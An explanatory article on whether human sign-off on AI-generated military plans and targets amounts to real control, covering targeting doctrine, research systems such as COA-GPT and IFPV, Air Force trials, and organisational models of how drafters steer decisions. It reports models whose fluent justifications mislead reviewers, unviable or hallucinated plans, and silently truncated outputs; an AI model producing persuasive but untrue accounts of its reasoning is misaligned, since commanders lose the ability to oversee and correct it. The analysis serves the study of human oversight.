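# Human Approval of AI-Generated Military Plans: When Sign-Off Becomes Delegation

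## Formal approval, actual authority and how military plans get signed

Armed forces plan operations and propose targets with the help of decision-support systems, software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. A commander, or an officer acting for the commander, approves a proposal before forces act on it. Officers, lawyers and researchers disagree about how much that approval is worth. Their disagreement is mostly about what happens between the proposal and the signature.

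An officer in an operations centre might use software that proposes buildings as targets, showing the coordinates, an image and a few lines of justification for each. The officer reads these, accepts the proposal and moves on to the next, accepting several dozen by the end of the shift. The log accurately shows that a named person with the proper authority made each decision. It does not show whether the officer could have told a bad proposal from a good one, or which alternatives the software discarded.

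Those decisions are the officer's own only under certain conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, lists four things a reviewer needs: adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse or stop an action. For the officer, information means access to the evidence behind the justification, including evidence against it. Competence includes knowing how this software tends to go wrong. The ability to refuse has to be practical because an officer may have the right to say no and still expect to face consequences for using it.

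Formal authority is the right to decide, as recognised in orders, law or doctrine. Real authority is effective control over the decision, whoever holds that right. A minister who signs whatever the department submits has formal authority but very little real authority. An officer who approves an AI-generated plan may be in the same position, but nobody can tell from the log whether this is the case.

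### From a commander's intent to a signed plan

A military plan begins with the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the conditions that should hold when it ends. The commander's staff then does most of the planning, in sections for intelligence, operations, logistics and future plans, with advice from a military lawyer.

In the American version of the process, the staff first analyses the mission to establish what higher headquarters has ordered, which facts are known, what the planners must assume, and which limits apply. It then drafts several courses of action (COAs), each a candidate plan for reaching the commander's objective that states which forces do what, where and when. Under planning doctrine, each COA should be feasible with the forces at hand, acceptable in its risks, and substantially different from the others, since three versions of one idea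 give a commander little to choose between.

Next the staff wargames each COA, with some officers playing the enemy, and notes where the plan breaks down. It compares the remaining COAs against criteria such as speed, expected losses and the burden on supply, and recommends one. The commander can accept the recommendation, change it, combine two COAs or tell the staff to start again. After the commander chooses a COA, the staff writes the detailed order and the commander signs it.

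The commander's judgement shapes the intent, the guidance that follows mission analysis and the choice of criteria well before the signature, so a quick signature may rest on a good deal of earlier thought. According to *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian policy institute CIGI, judgement in war involves weighing uncertainty, interpreting context, questioning assumptions, and balancing military necessity against legal and humanitarian duties. Much of that happens in the wargame and in the arguments around it. If software drafts and compares the courses of action in minutes, and the commander first sees the plan as a finished recommendation, the commander has to exercise nearly all of that judgement at final approval.

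### From nomination to strike

Targets follow a related path with more checkpoints. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American armed forces' shared manual on targeting, describes a cycle whose steps can overlap. In simplified form, a target prepared in advance passes through six of them:

1. **Nomination.** A unit or agency proposes that a person, place or object be added to the list of things that forces may attack. This proposal is a target nomination. Analysts open an electronic folder for the intelligence, operational and legal information about it.
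2. **Vetting.** Intelligence agencies check whether the thing is what the nominating unit believes it to be. This step is optional. The manual reserves it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, because vetting everything would overwhelm the agencies. A doubtful answer does not take away the commander's authority to strike.
3. **Validation.** A board or similar body checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how forces may use force. Targets that pass go onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if conditions apply. A separate no-strike list holds protected places such as hospitals and schools.
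4. **Prioritisation.** Each component of the force (air, land, sea and so on) puts forward the targets it wants struck in a given period. Staff merge these into one ranked draft, which may hold more targets than the available forces can attack.
5. **Weapon choice and civilian-harm estimate.** Specialists match weapons to the target, and trained, certified staff normally estimate the risk to civilians and their property. The manual does not allow a number alone to settle whether to strike. Cases above a set threshold go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.
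6. **Approval.** Planners brief the commander on their reasoning. The commander approves the ranked list, rejects it or approves it with changes, and orders then go out to the units.

The commander therefore approves a list based on a briefing. The people who prepare that briefing also work from summaries, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff have component staffs condense each long target folder into a short brief. This was standard practice before any AI system took part. Most of the protection against error comes from the earlier steps, where people with different training and employers look at the same target. Commanders also face some pressure not to make late changes, since the manual cautions them that removing one seemingly isolated target may make a whole list ineffective.

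Everything so far describes deliberate targeting, which applies when there is time to put a target into a plan or into the air tasking order, the recurring order that assigns aircraft to missions. Dynamic targeting handles targets that forces identify too late for that, or whose status changes during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. The difference is timing, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targets with fixed ones and dynamic targets with mobile ones. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a newly discovered bunker may be a dynamic target.

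A dynamic target goes through six quicker steps: find, fix (confirm its identity and position), track, target, engage and assess. The "target" step alone covers validation, the legal check, the choice of weapon, the harm estimate and the decision to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general standard of rigour as for deliberate targets but accept that analysts may describe the target in less detail. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can complete almost the whole sequence, with a much shorter approval. The officer who approves a dynamic target has less time than a commander reviewing the next day's target list, and fewer people have checked the target beforehand.

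### A working test

Whether an approval did anything depends on whether the outcome would have differed if the proposal had been wrong. If the officer would have signed off on a flawed proposal in nearly the same way, the approval is nominal.

The share of proposals that an officer accepts does not answer the question. Suppose that a system sends 1,000 proposals and 50 of them are flawed. One officer rejects 45 of the flawed proposals and 5 sound ones. Another officer, exhausted, rejects 50 more or less at random. Both have an approval rate of 95%. But the first officer lets 5 flawed proposals through and the second lets through about 47. The useful quantity is the gap between two probabilities:

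P(approve | sound) − P(approve | flawed)

The gap is about 0.9 (0.995 − 0.10) for the first officer and about zero for the second. The second officer's 50 rejections only make the review look more careful than it is.

"Wrong" can mean that the software misidentified the building, relied on old information, understated the likely harm to civilians or strayed outside the commander's guidance. With a COA, it can also mean that a better plan existed and never reached the commander. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) is mainly concerned with that last fault. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes commanders as "structurally present but functionally absent" in workflows where software decides which options they see, reducing their choice to approving the only one on the screen.

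Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, used there to mean giving too much weight to one visible option among several. Rules on delegation do not address the problem either, because they settle who may decide and assume that this person can see the alternatives. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, makes the same point more generally: these systems structure the decision before the human enters it. So the test has to cover omissions, because an officer might catch every flaw in the proposals on the screen and still not notice that the best option was missing.

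The test cannot classify a single approval, because it concerns how an arrangement behaves over many proposals, some sound and some not. It also does not assign blame. A conscientious officer deceived by a good decoy will approve the strike just as a careless one would, so the approval gives no protection against that kind of error. The test is based on outcomes, so an officer who spots the flaw and objects, but whose objection does not stop the strike, has exercised judgement without having real authority.

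Actual authority also requires more than a list of design features. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), a design proposal, argues that having a person "in the loop" is too weak a safeguard and calls for four properties instead: staff can reject an output without breaking the workflow, they can trace the model, data and rules behind it, ambiguous or grave cases go to higher review automatically, and no output can trigger an attack by itself. These properties make refusal possible, but the ability to refuse is of no use to an officer who never has grounds to do so.

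### Delegation, reliance and empty approval

Discussions of military AI often confuse three arrangements that look similar from outside because, in each, a senior commander does not personally examine every target.

Lawful delegation transfers the right to decide to someone else. The joint force commander may delegate target validation, or approval of the ranked target list, to a subordinate. The U.S. Air Force likewise describes an air commander's operational authority as delegated from the joint force commander. The orders then show that a different named person holds formal authority, and that person answers for the result.

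A commander who relies on good staff work keeps the right to decide. The commander signs without redoing the analysis because other people have done it and would have stopped a bad target. In this case, the test of whether the outcome depends on the proposal being sound should apply to the whole chain, not just to the last signature. If a lawyer or an analyst reliably catches flaws, the chain passes that test even when the commander changes nothing.

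An official who approves a plan without examining it also keeps formal authority, but no one catches errors between the proposal and the strike. Each person in the chain may even assume that someone else has checked the plan.

Commanders have always signed plans that they did not write. The order for a large operation, with its annexes, can run to hundreds of pages, and no general verifies every page. The practice works tolerably well for several reasons. The commander can question the officer who drafted a paragraph, and that officer can admit that it rests on one shaky report. After some months together, the commander knows whose estimates tend to be optimistic. The drafters' mistakes are partly independent, so there is a fair chance that one person will catch another's error. And a human staff can write only so much in a day, which keeps the volume of proposals roughly in proportion to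 the time available to read them.

A machine drafter changes these conditions to different degrees. The limit on volume largely disappears, because software can produce proposals faster than anyone can check them. Independence suffers when one system feeds several steps. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes public demonstrations of the Pentagon's Maven Smart System in which a user can select an AI-detected target, compare ways to strike it and order the strike in one interface. If the detection, the supporting image and the ranking all rely on the same model and data, a single error may look like three separate confirmations. Questioning the drafter also becomes less informative, because a language model's fluent explanation of a recommendation may not be a true account of what produced it. Familiarity with the drafter becomes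 outdated faster, since an update can change how the software errs.

Software can also improve planning. It can link each claim to its source, which a hurried human brief often fails to do, and it may turn up a course of action that a tired staff would have missed. Kahn (2025), an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and can add to the load on people already under stress. Kahn points out that armed forces have handed tasks to machines for decades, often rightly. F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer does better than they would, though they remain responsible.

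The carrier example shows that human intervention is not valuable in itself, but it transfers poorly to targeting. A bad launch is obvious within seconds, and engineers can test the same manoeuvre repeatedly. Long after a strike, it may still be unknown whether the man in the building was a fighter. The division of roles in a launch is also explicit. Under the flight manual, the pilot must stay out of the loop, and nobody records the angle of climb as the pilot's decision. An armed force could be equally open about relying on software for some class of targets, and the commander who authorised that arrangement would then answer for it. The officer at the screen may rely on software just as heavily, while the log credits every choice to the officer.

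Reasonable reliance can turn into empty approval in several ways. Whoever drafts a plan selects the options and facts the commander sees. Commanders approve whole categories of target in advance. The number of proposals rises while staff and review time shrink. People come to defer to advice that is usually right, and miss the rare error in a long run of sound proposals.

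## How language models generate courses of action for military staffs

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text that writes text in reply to instructions. Much of a military plan is text, so a staff officer can give a model an order, a description of the terrain and a list of forces, and ask it for a course of action (COA). How much the approving commander can learn from the answer depends largely on what the request included and how the result was checked.

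### COA-GPT, step by step

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), working at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, described one such system in full in *COA-GPT*, including the wording of its instructions. The system used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. COA-GPT is now dated, but later designs still use most of its parts.

The instructions to the model, called the prompt, have a fixed part and a part that changes with the mission. The fixed part describes the model as an assistant to a military commander. It includes a few sentences of doctrine that do little more than name six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive tasks. It also limits the model to two types of command. A unit can move to a point on the map and fight whatever it meets on the way, or it can attack a specific enemy unit. The model must give every friendly unit a command.

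The mission part gives the objective, the terrain and the forces. In the test scenario, friendly forces had to cross a river from west to east over several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize a point in the far corner of the map. The terrain description was a short paragraph with the coordinates of four bridges. A list gave the type and exact position of every unit, 16 friendly and 17 enemy. Few real staffs have such a list for the enemy. One version of the system also received a satellite image with the units drawn on it.

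The model returns a structured file with a name for the plan, a short description of the strategy and one command per unit. Other software turns the file into arrows on a map. The template requires the model to explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the alternatives. A staff would normally test a COA against these criteria itself, but here the commander receives each plan with the model's own argument that it passes.

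The commander can then comment in ordinary language, and the model rewrites the plan. In their experiment, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments, fixed in advance, for every plan. In the first, they told the model to have both aviation units attack the enemy's aviation unit. In the second, they told it to send only the scout unit to hold one bridge and to split the remaining ground forces into two groups to advance on the two enemy artillery units. The second comment is itself most of a plan, so an improvement after it shows that the model can carry out an officer's idea. It is little evidence of whether an officer would notice a fault in the model's idea, because nobody in the experiment had to look for one.

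COA-GPT also simulates the final COA after the commander approves it, instead of wargaming it before, and then reports how it performed. The commander could presumably withdraw approval after a bad result, but bases the original approval on a map and a summary.

### How the plans scored

The simulation ran in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, with game units standing in for tanks, infantry and aircraft. The score was simple:

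score = 10 × (bridge crossings + enemy units destroyed − retreats over a bridge − friendly units lost)

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times, for a total of fifty battles per version. The effective sample is much smaller than fifty because the game is mostly deterministic, so nearly all the variation comes from differences among the five plans.

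Even without human comments, the text-only version of COA-GPT beat the earlier AI methods on average. Those methods used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and the best of them needed 112,000 simulated battles to train. With comments, the best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4% lower on average than a human expert who played the scenario 15 times with mouse and keyboard.

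COA-GPT did less well on casualties, losing more friendly units than the other methods, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because each COA-GPT unit kept its first order until the end of the battle, whereas the expert and the earlier programs could adjust throughout. The score partly hides the difference because gains elsewhere can offset losses. Suppose one plan gets 16 units across the river, destroys 12 enemy units and loses 8 of its own, and another gets 14 across, destroys 10 and loses 4. Both score 200, but a commander would hardly consider them equally good.

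### Designs of 2026

Later designs tend to split the work among several components. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a system that follows the stages of staff planning in order. Park works at South Korea's defence ministry and Kim at its defence research agency. A language model would extract stated and implied tasks from the higher headquarters' order, while other models analysed terrain and sensor reports to build a picture of the enemy. The system would then generate several courses of action, wargame each against the enemy's most likely plan, compare their chances of success, expected losses and reliability, and recommend one.

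Much of that enemy picture would be educated guesswork. A generative model would use doctrine and terrain to estimate the positions of enemy units that observers have not found, such as artillery behind a ridge. The map would show observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines, so a reviewer could quickly see how much of the plan rests on estimates. Park and colleagues also want the commander to see how the system derived each predicted outcome and in which phase a plan gains or loses its advantage.

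Park and colleagues report no tests, so nobody knows yet whether officers would understand or use these explanations. They also propose that the same model could generate both the enemy's plans and the friendly ones, which would weaken the wargame as a check. If the model never generates a certain enemy manoeuvre, no friendly plan will be tested against it.

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built and tested at Zhengzhou University in China. In its planning half, one component proposes routes, a second estimates each route's success, losses and time, and a third assigns timed actions to bombers and fighters. A rule-based checker sends back drafts that break limits on resources, timing or the logic of the actions. The other half tests finished plans against an enemy that reacts. A small language model, further trained on recorded simulator battles, predicts where the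 most important aircraft will go so that the defence can meet them.

The paper reports that its planner succeeded in 86% of missions, compared with 72% for a single language model planning in one step. This is a gain of 14 percentage points, or 19.4% in relative terms. Average aircraft losses fell from 2.28 to 1.33. These gains come from dividing up the planning, not from the verifying half of the system, because the comparison used a simpler opponent without the predictive model. In a separate comparison against the predictive enemy, the planner succeeded in 61% of battles, and the next best planner, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 49%.

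### What a simulator's score can establish

A score of this kind depends heavily on who plays the enemy, so a commander would learn very little from the score alone. Huang and colleagues tested plans by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 against three opponents in their difficult scenario. The plans succeeded in 53% of runs against the predictive enemy, 65% against the simpler one and 100% against GLM-5, another general-purpose model.

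Rankings are a little more reliable. Huang and colleagues had a language model and human experts rank seven plans from their descriptions, then compared both rankings with the simulator's. The experts' order matched the simulator's except that they swapped the top two. The language model ranked one plan fourth that both the experts and the simulator ranked sixth, because its description read well even though the plan involved flying into the enemy's defences. This is modest evidence in favour of human review, at least when experts have only seven plans to read. However, a separate table of seven plans gives Plan 7 the highest success rate against the predictive enemy, 73%, while the ranking puts Plan 7 last. If the plans are numbered the same way, the simulator's results are inconsistent about which plan is worst.

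A simulation can show whether a plan is executable under the simulator's rules, and a plan that fails against a weak opponent is worth reexamining. Success in a simulation is much weaker evidence that a plan would work in a war. COA-GPT's ground opponents drove to fixed positions and waited. IFPV's battlefield is flat, and a battle lasts at most 20 simulated seconds. Both planners start with correct enemy positions, so the tests leave out bad intelligence, one of the more common reasons real plans fail. Neither score measures harm to civilians, legality, or whether an attack would widen the war, although escalation is a known concern with language models.

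### The Air Force sprints of 2025

The U.S. Air Force has compared machine-made plans with those of serving personnel in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each round, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for one part of directing an air battle. Military crews then work through simulated problems.

In the first round, in April 2025, crews ran one scenario with their existing tools and a similar one with the prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force reported a sevenfold gain in speed, with no more mistakes than humans made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of that gain may come from practice, since the crews had already worked through one scenario before the second.

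The second round, in July, covered the narrower task of choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports recommendations in under ten seconds, 30 times as many options as human-only teams produced, and accuracy "on par with human performance". Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case only 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, though the department says a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

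Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that runs the series, was more guarded that September. He told reporters that the tools produced ten COAs in about eight seconds, while human crews took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable COAs". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* includes his example of a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. He partly blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks. Breaking Defense pointed out that subtle errors like these are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

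The general's remark and the official account conflict less than they seem to. Machine plans can be as accurate as human plans and still often be unworkable, if human plans are often unworkable too. The third round, held in September 2025 with American, British and Canadian personnel, suggests that human plans can be. Its problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the official account, reports that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid" (the phrase it uses for the human plans), compared with 48% of the human crews'.

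| | Second round (July 2025) | Third round (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to identified targets | Produce COAs across air, sea, space and cyber |
| Machine time | About 8 seconds | Under one minute |
| Human time | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Options per problem | 10 machine, 3 human, by the general's account | No figure published in the official account |
| Machine validity | "On par" with humans; 70% in one case | 97% for the best tool |
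| Human validity | No figure published in the official account | 48% |

The 97% should be treated with caution because it belongs to the best of several tools, while the 48% describes human crews in general. Henley gives no figure for the other tools. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, gave further reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, one hour and a lot of pressure. Most participants knew air operations but had little experience of the other domains, and they worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. Both sides received about 20 pages of background documents, but the company behind the best tool had first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative passages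 into a form its software could use. The machine's time of under a minute presumably excludes this considerable human staff work.

A few days into the third round, the general said the tools had failed to allow for cloud in the second. The third round's simulation did not fully include weather, and people announced effects such as airfield closures manually, so the jump to 97% does not show that the tools had overcome this weakness. The official account also leaves out how many plans the raters assessed, what counted as viable, and whether the raters knew which plans came from a machine.

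Even if the 97% figure is accurate, reviewers still need to look for errors. If errors are independent, about a quarter of ten-COA batches will contain at least one COA that is not viable. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave a good foundation, and said this had increased trust in the system. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations, and that generating COAs is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

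In May 2026 the Air Force began linking AI tools that handle successive planning steps. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes an experiment in which one tool identified what the sensors had picked up, a second matched capabilities to it, and a third generated courses of action (COAs). Each tool works from the output of the one before, so the tools do not check one another even though different companies built them. If each were right 97% of the time and no later step corrected an earlier mistake, the chain would be right about 91% of the time. One officer reported completing five or six taskings in the time that one had taken. The team had not finished analysing the data, and Ohlund discussed speed and the number of viable options but did not say what share of the generated COAs were valid.

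### Grading the analysis behind a plan

The sprints gave planners a problem and asked for a workable answer. In real operations, the staff first has to work out what the problem is. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested that step with ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve staff documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory. The researchers asked twenty language models for a mission analysis of no more than 3,000 words. A separate language model graded the analyses against 1,257 pass-or-fail items that experts had drawn up in advance.

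The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Briefs from the sixteen models in the main comparison contained 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those a reader had to assemble from several documents, and 33% of those a reader had to infer. In one scenario, the United States intervenes to protect Cuban civilians but also has instructions to plan for regime change. A sound brief should note the tension between these aims and keep them separate. The models were also much better at including stated limits (72%) than at identifying the information a commander would need to decide (31%).

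About 60% of the missed requirements were omissions, and under 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. This breakdown comes from a keyword search that left 28% of cases unclassified. Each brief also contained three to five errors from a list the experts had prepared, such as treating an attribution made with moderate confidence as established fact. In two scenarios, a content filter cut off nearly all of the briefs by one model, Claude Fable 5.1, mid-sentence and with no message explaining why.

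No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so these results don't show that the models are worse than a human staff. Experienced planners agreed only moderately when they graded the same briefs (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Each model also received everything in one prompt, and a system that worked in stages might do better. Still, the results matter for interpreting the Air Force figures, because a COA can be a viable answer to a problem that the analysis has misstated, and a viability rating would not reveal that error.

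### What armed forces have fielded

There is much less public evidence from actual use than from experiments. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, announced Thunderforge, a programme to bring AI tools, including language models, into the planning staffs of major commands. Scale AI leads it, and the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to be the first users. The announcement documents the contract and its aims but is not evidence about the quality of the plans. Three of the four people who wrote *MA-Bench* work at Scale AI, which has a stake in planning software. *MA-Bench* reports rather sobering results for the models available for such software, but it did not test Thunderforge.

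Outsiders know little about the Maven Smart System beyond the public demonstrations that CSIS describes. Park and colleagues cite a March 2026 *Washington Post* report that the U.S. military had integrated Anthropic's Claude model into Maven to help analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets. This is second-hand press reporting, and it concerns targets more than whole plans. The public evidence does not establish what input the model receives, how often its output is wrong, or whether officers can see the options it ranked low.

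The Air Force says it plans to move tools from its sprints to classified networks once it has validated them. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later round with that purpose but gives no figures for speed or validity. In China, IFPV is a documented university experiment, but it does not show whether the People's Liberation Army uses anything like it for planning. Park and colleagues say that secrecy makes the maturity of all such systems hard to judge.

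### What reaches the reviewer

COA-GPT shows the user a name, a paragraph of explanation and a map with arrows. It can offer several courses of action, but in the experiment the prompt asked for only one, so the user saw no alternative. In IFPV, the first component keeps its most promising routes and drops the rest before detailed planning. The commander would get a report on each plan's success rate, its cost and how far the aircraft strayed from their planned tracks. Neither design gives the commander a record of which options it discarded and why.

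A person or a program has to narrow 300 solutions to a problem down to a handful. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the goal is to give the right commander the "highest quality menu of decisions". Whoever writes the rule for ranking the 300 does much of the choosing before the commander sees the options, and a short menu can also influence which one the commander picks.

Software could attach more to each plan: the document behind every important fact, how certain that fact is, the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were false, and the best option it rejected. The dashed outlines in the South Korean proposal are a small example. These attachments help a reviewer check what is in the plan but are less useful for finding what the model never considered. Omissions were the most common fault in *MA-Bench*, where the grader could detect them because experts had listed 74 to 170 items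 to check for each scenario beforehand. A commander with a finished brief has no such list unless someone on the staff reads the source documents and at least outlines the analysis before opening the model's version.

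## How the drafter of a plan shapes the decision

A commander who approves a plan from a name, a paragraph and a map takes most of what lies behind them on trust. The social scientist Herbert Simon studied this kind of dependence in human organisations. His *Administrative Behavior* (1997, first published in 1947) gives a military example. The machine gunner does the fighting, but the major probably has more influence on the battle than any single gunner, because the major decides where the gunner will stand and what the objective will be. The gunner still decides when to fire, but within choices that the major has narrowed.

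Subordinates also influence their superiors in this way. The major tells the gunner where to stand, but relies on staff to report where the enemy is and what the battalion could do about it.

### Decision premises

A decision premise is a fact, value or option that a decision-maker takes as given. Simon distinguished factual premises, about how things are, from value premises, about what ought to happen. *Herbert A. Simon*, a lecture note by Simonsen (1994), quotes the case of a foreman who runs a park. The foreman's factual premises are budgets, working methods and unit costs, and the value premises are the standards of appearance and cleanliness that legislators and the public expect. If someone gives the foreman a wrong figure for the cost of planting, the foreman may cut grass instead, without being ordered to.

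A decision to strike might rest on a factual premise that a building houses a command post and a value premise that destroying a command post justifies a certain risk to civilians. The options might be to attack tonight or keep watching, and they also become premises once the commander treats the list as complete. Simon held that anyone studying an organisation should look at the premises of its decisions. Here, that means asking where each premise came from as well as who signed the plan.

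In the passage that Simonsen quotes, Simon says that a subordinate accepts a superior's authority by letting the superior's decision guide the subordinate's own choices without considering whether the decision is good. Simon is describing the authority of superiors over subordinates, but his definition depends on behaviour. A general who adopts a recommendation without considering its merits behaves as the subordinate does, regardless of formal rank.

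Simon pointed out that people think of only a few of the possible alternatives. They usually look for a course of action that is good enough, which he called satisficing, instead of comparing the consequences of every alternative as an ideal decision-maker would. This gives an advantage to whoever supplies the first adequate plan. A commander who already has a workable plan has little reason to ask what else was possible, so software that produces one in seconds can end the search very early.

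### One report on its way to the screen

Information also changes as it moves up through an organisation. A person who has studied a body of evidence usually passes on a conclusion without the evidence, so the recipient cannot see how doubtful the conclusion was. March and Simon coined the term "uncertainty absorption" for this in *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958).

The following invented report concerns a walled compound with a mast on one of its roofs.

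| Stage | What goes forward | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Drone camera | 40 minutes of infrared video | What happened in the compound during the rest of the day |
| Image recognition | "Military antenna" | The scores behind the label: 72% military antenna, 21% civilian telephone mast, 7% something else |
| Matching with a radio intercept | "Military transmitter at Building 14" | Eight other buildings from which the signal could have come |
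| Analyst's entry | "Command post", chosen from a fixed menu | The word "probably", and a remark that families may be sheltering there |
| Ranking | A score of 0.91 | What the score measures, which is likeness to command posts confirmed earlier |
| Commander's screen | "Command post, Building 14, 0.91, strike 22:10 to 22:40" | The age of the video, and the name of the analyst |

Suppose the 72% is accurate and, if the antenna is military, there is an 80% chance that the signal came from Building 14. Suppose also that if the antenna is military and the signal did come from Building 14, there is a 75% chance that the building is a command post rather than, say, a relay station. If the target is valid only when all three hold, the probability that it is valid is 0.72 × 0.80 × 0.75, or about 43%. The ranking software may have correctly calculated the 0.91 that the commander sees, but it treated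 the earlier labels as certain.

The commander may also mistake the video and the intercept for two independent sources that agree. The matching software picked Building 14 out of nine because of the antenna on its roof, so if the antenna belongs to a telephone company, both pieces of evidence fail.

Nobody in this example was careless. The drone had other places to film, and the menu makes thousands of entries searchable. If an organisation sent all its evidence to the commander, the commander would have to do everyone's work. But a later reader cannot learn of the original doubt without going back to the material. An important remark can also be lost, as an analyst's note was in the case of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

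### When the superior knows too little to disagree

How much control a superior loses in this way depends on how often they know enough to choose differently. Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled this relationship mathematically in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, with company boards and managers as typical cases.

In the model, a superior and a subordinate face at least three possible projects that look identical until someone investigates. The superior learns the value of all of them with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A superior who is informed picks the best project from the superior's own point of view. A superior who is not informed approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could end in disaster and the proposal is, on average, better than nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore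 decides with probability

(1 − E) × e

Suppose a planning system finds a good option 95% of the time (e = 0.95). If the commander independently understands the options half the time (E = 0.5), the system's proposal determines the decision in about 48% of cases. If the commander understands them only 5% of the time, the share rises to about 90%, even though the commander's formal authority is the same.

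A fall from 0.5 to 0.05 can occur even if the commander works as hard as before. Aghion and Tirole also consider a superior who has to divide a limited effort among several subordinates. If the subordinates know as much as before, the superior's best total effort stays the same, so with ten times as many proposals, each gets a tenth of the effort.

The cost of losing control depends on how closely the two sides' aims agree. Let α be the value to the superior of the subordinate's favourite project, as a share of the value of the superior's own favourite. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the superior can expect

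E + (1 − E) × e × α

The drop in E reduces this from 0.93 to 0.86 when agreement is close (α = 0.9), and from 0.74 to 0.50 when it is poor (α = 0.5). So a commander whose planning system closely reflects the commander's intent can approve nearly everything unread and lose fairly little on average. The commander loses much more this way if the system ranks plans by enemy losses and the commander also cares about civilians or escalation.

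The model also explains why good drafters get little scrutiny. The benefit of a small increase in E is proportional to 1 − αe. With α at 0.9, that is 0.55 for a subordinate who is informed half the time but only 0.145 for one who is informed 95% of the time. Checking the better drafter is therefore worth about three-quarters less, and a sensible superior with other work to do will check less. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, because the superior in the model is not making a mistake by checking less.

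Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the superior can start investigating only after the proposal arrives, and every delay uses up part of the project's useful life. The superior investigates for less time when that life is shorter, and approves without checking if the two sides' aims are close enough.

Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in this loss of control, because a subordinate who expects to get their way works harder to find good projects. That benefit mostly disappears when the subordinate is software, which runs the same search however often a commander overrules it. The human analysts around the software may still respond as Aghion and Tirole predict. But they may also stop proposing things they expect the commander to reject, so Aghion and Tirole caution against judging control simply by how often a superior overrules people.

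### Take it or leave it

A commander can lose control even with complete knowledge of the plan. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed votes on local budgets, such as those for public schools in Oregon. An official who wants to spend as much as possible puts one figure to the voters. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law. The voters know what they want and what each result would mean for them, but they cannot propose a different figure.

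The same reasoning applies to a commander who can only accept or refuse a plan. On a scale of force from 0 to 100, the commander's ideal might be 40 and the planner's 90. Suppose the commander dislikes too much force as much as too little, and doing nothing would be as bad for the commander as a level of 20, which is 20 points below the ideal. The commander will then accept anything up to 20 points above the ideal, so the planner can get 60.

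Now suppose that the enemy advances and doing nothing becomes as bad as a level of 0. The commander will accept anything up to 40 points from the ideal, so the planner can get 80. The commander's own view of the right amount of force has not changed. As long as doing nothing falls short of the commander's ideal, and up to the planner's own ideal of 90, the general rule is

highest level the planner can get = 2 × 40 − position of inaction

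At 60 or 80, the commander is no better off than with no plan, because the planner has taken the entire gain. A real planner will rarely get all of it. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the official knows the voters' preferences exactly, but a planner who misjudges the commander's limit and proposes 85 will be refused. The model therefore gives an upper bound on what the planner can get.

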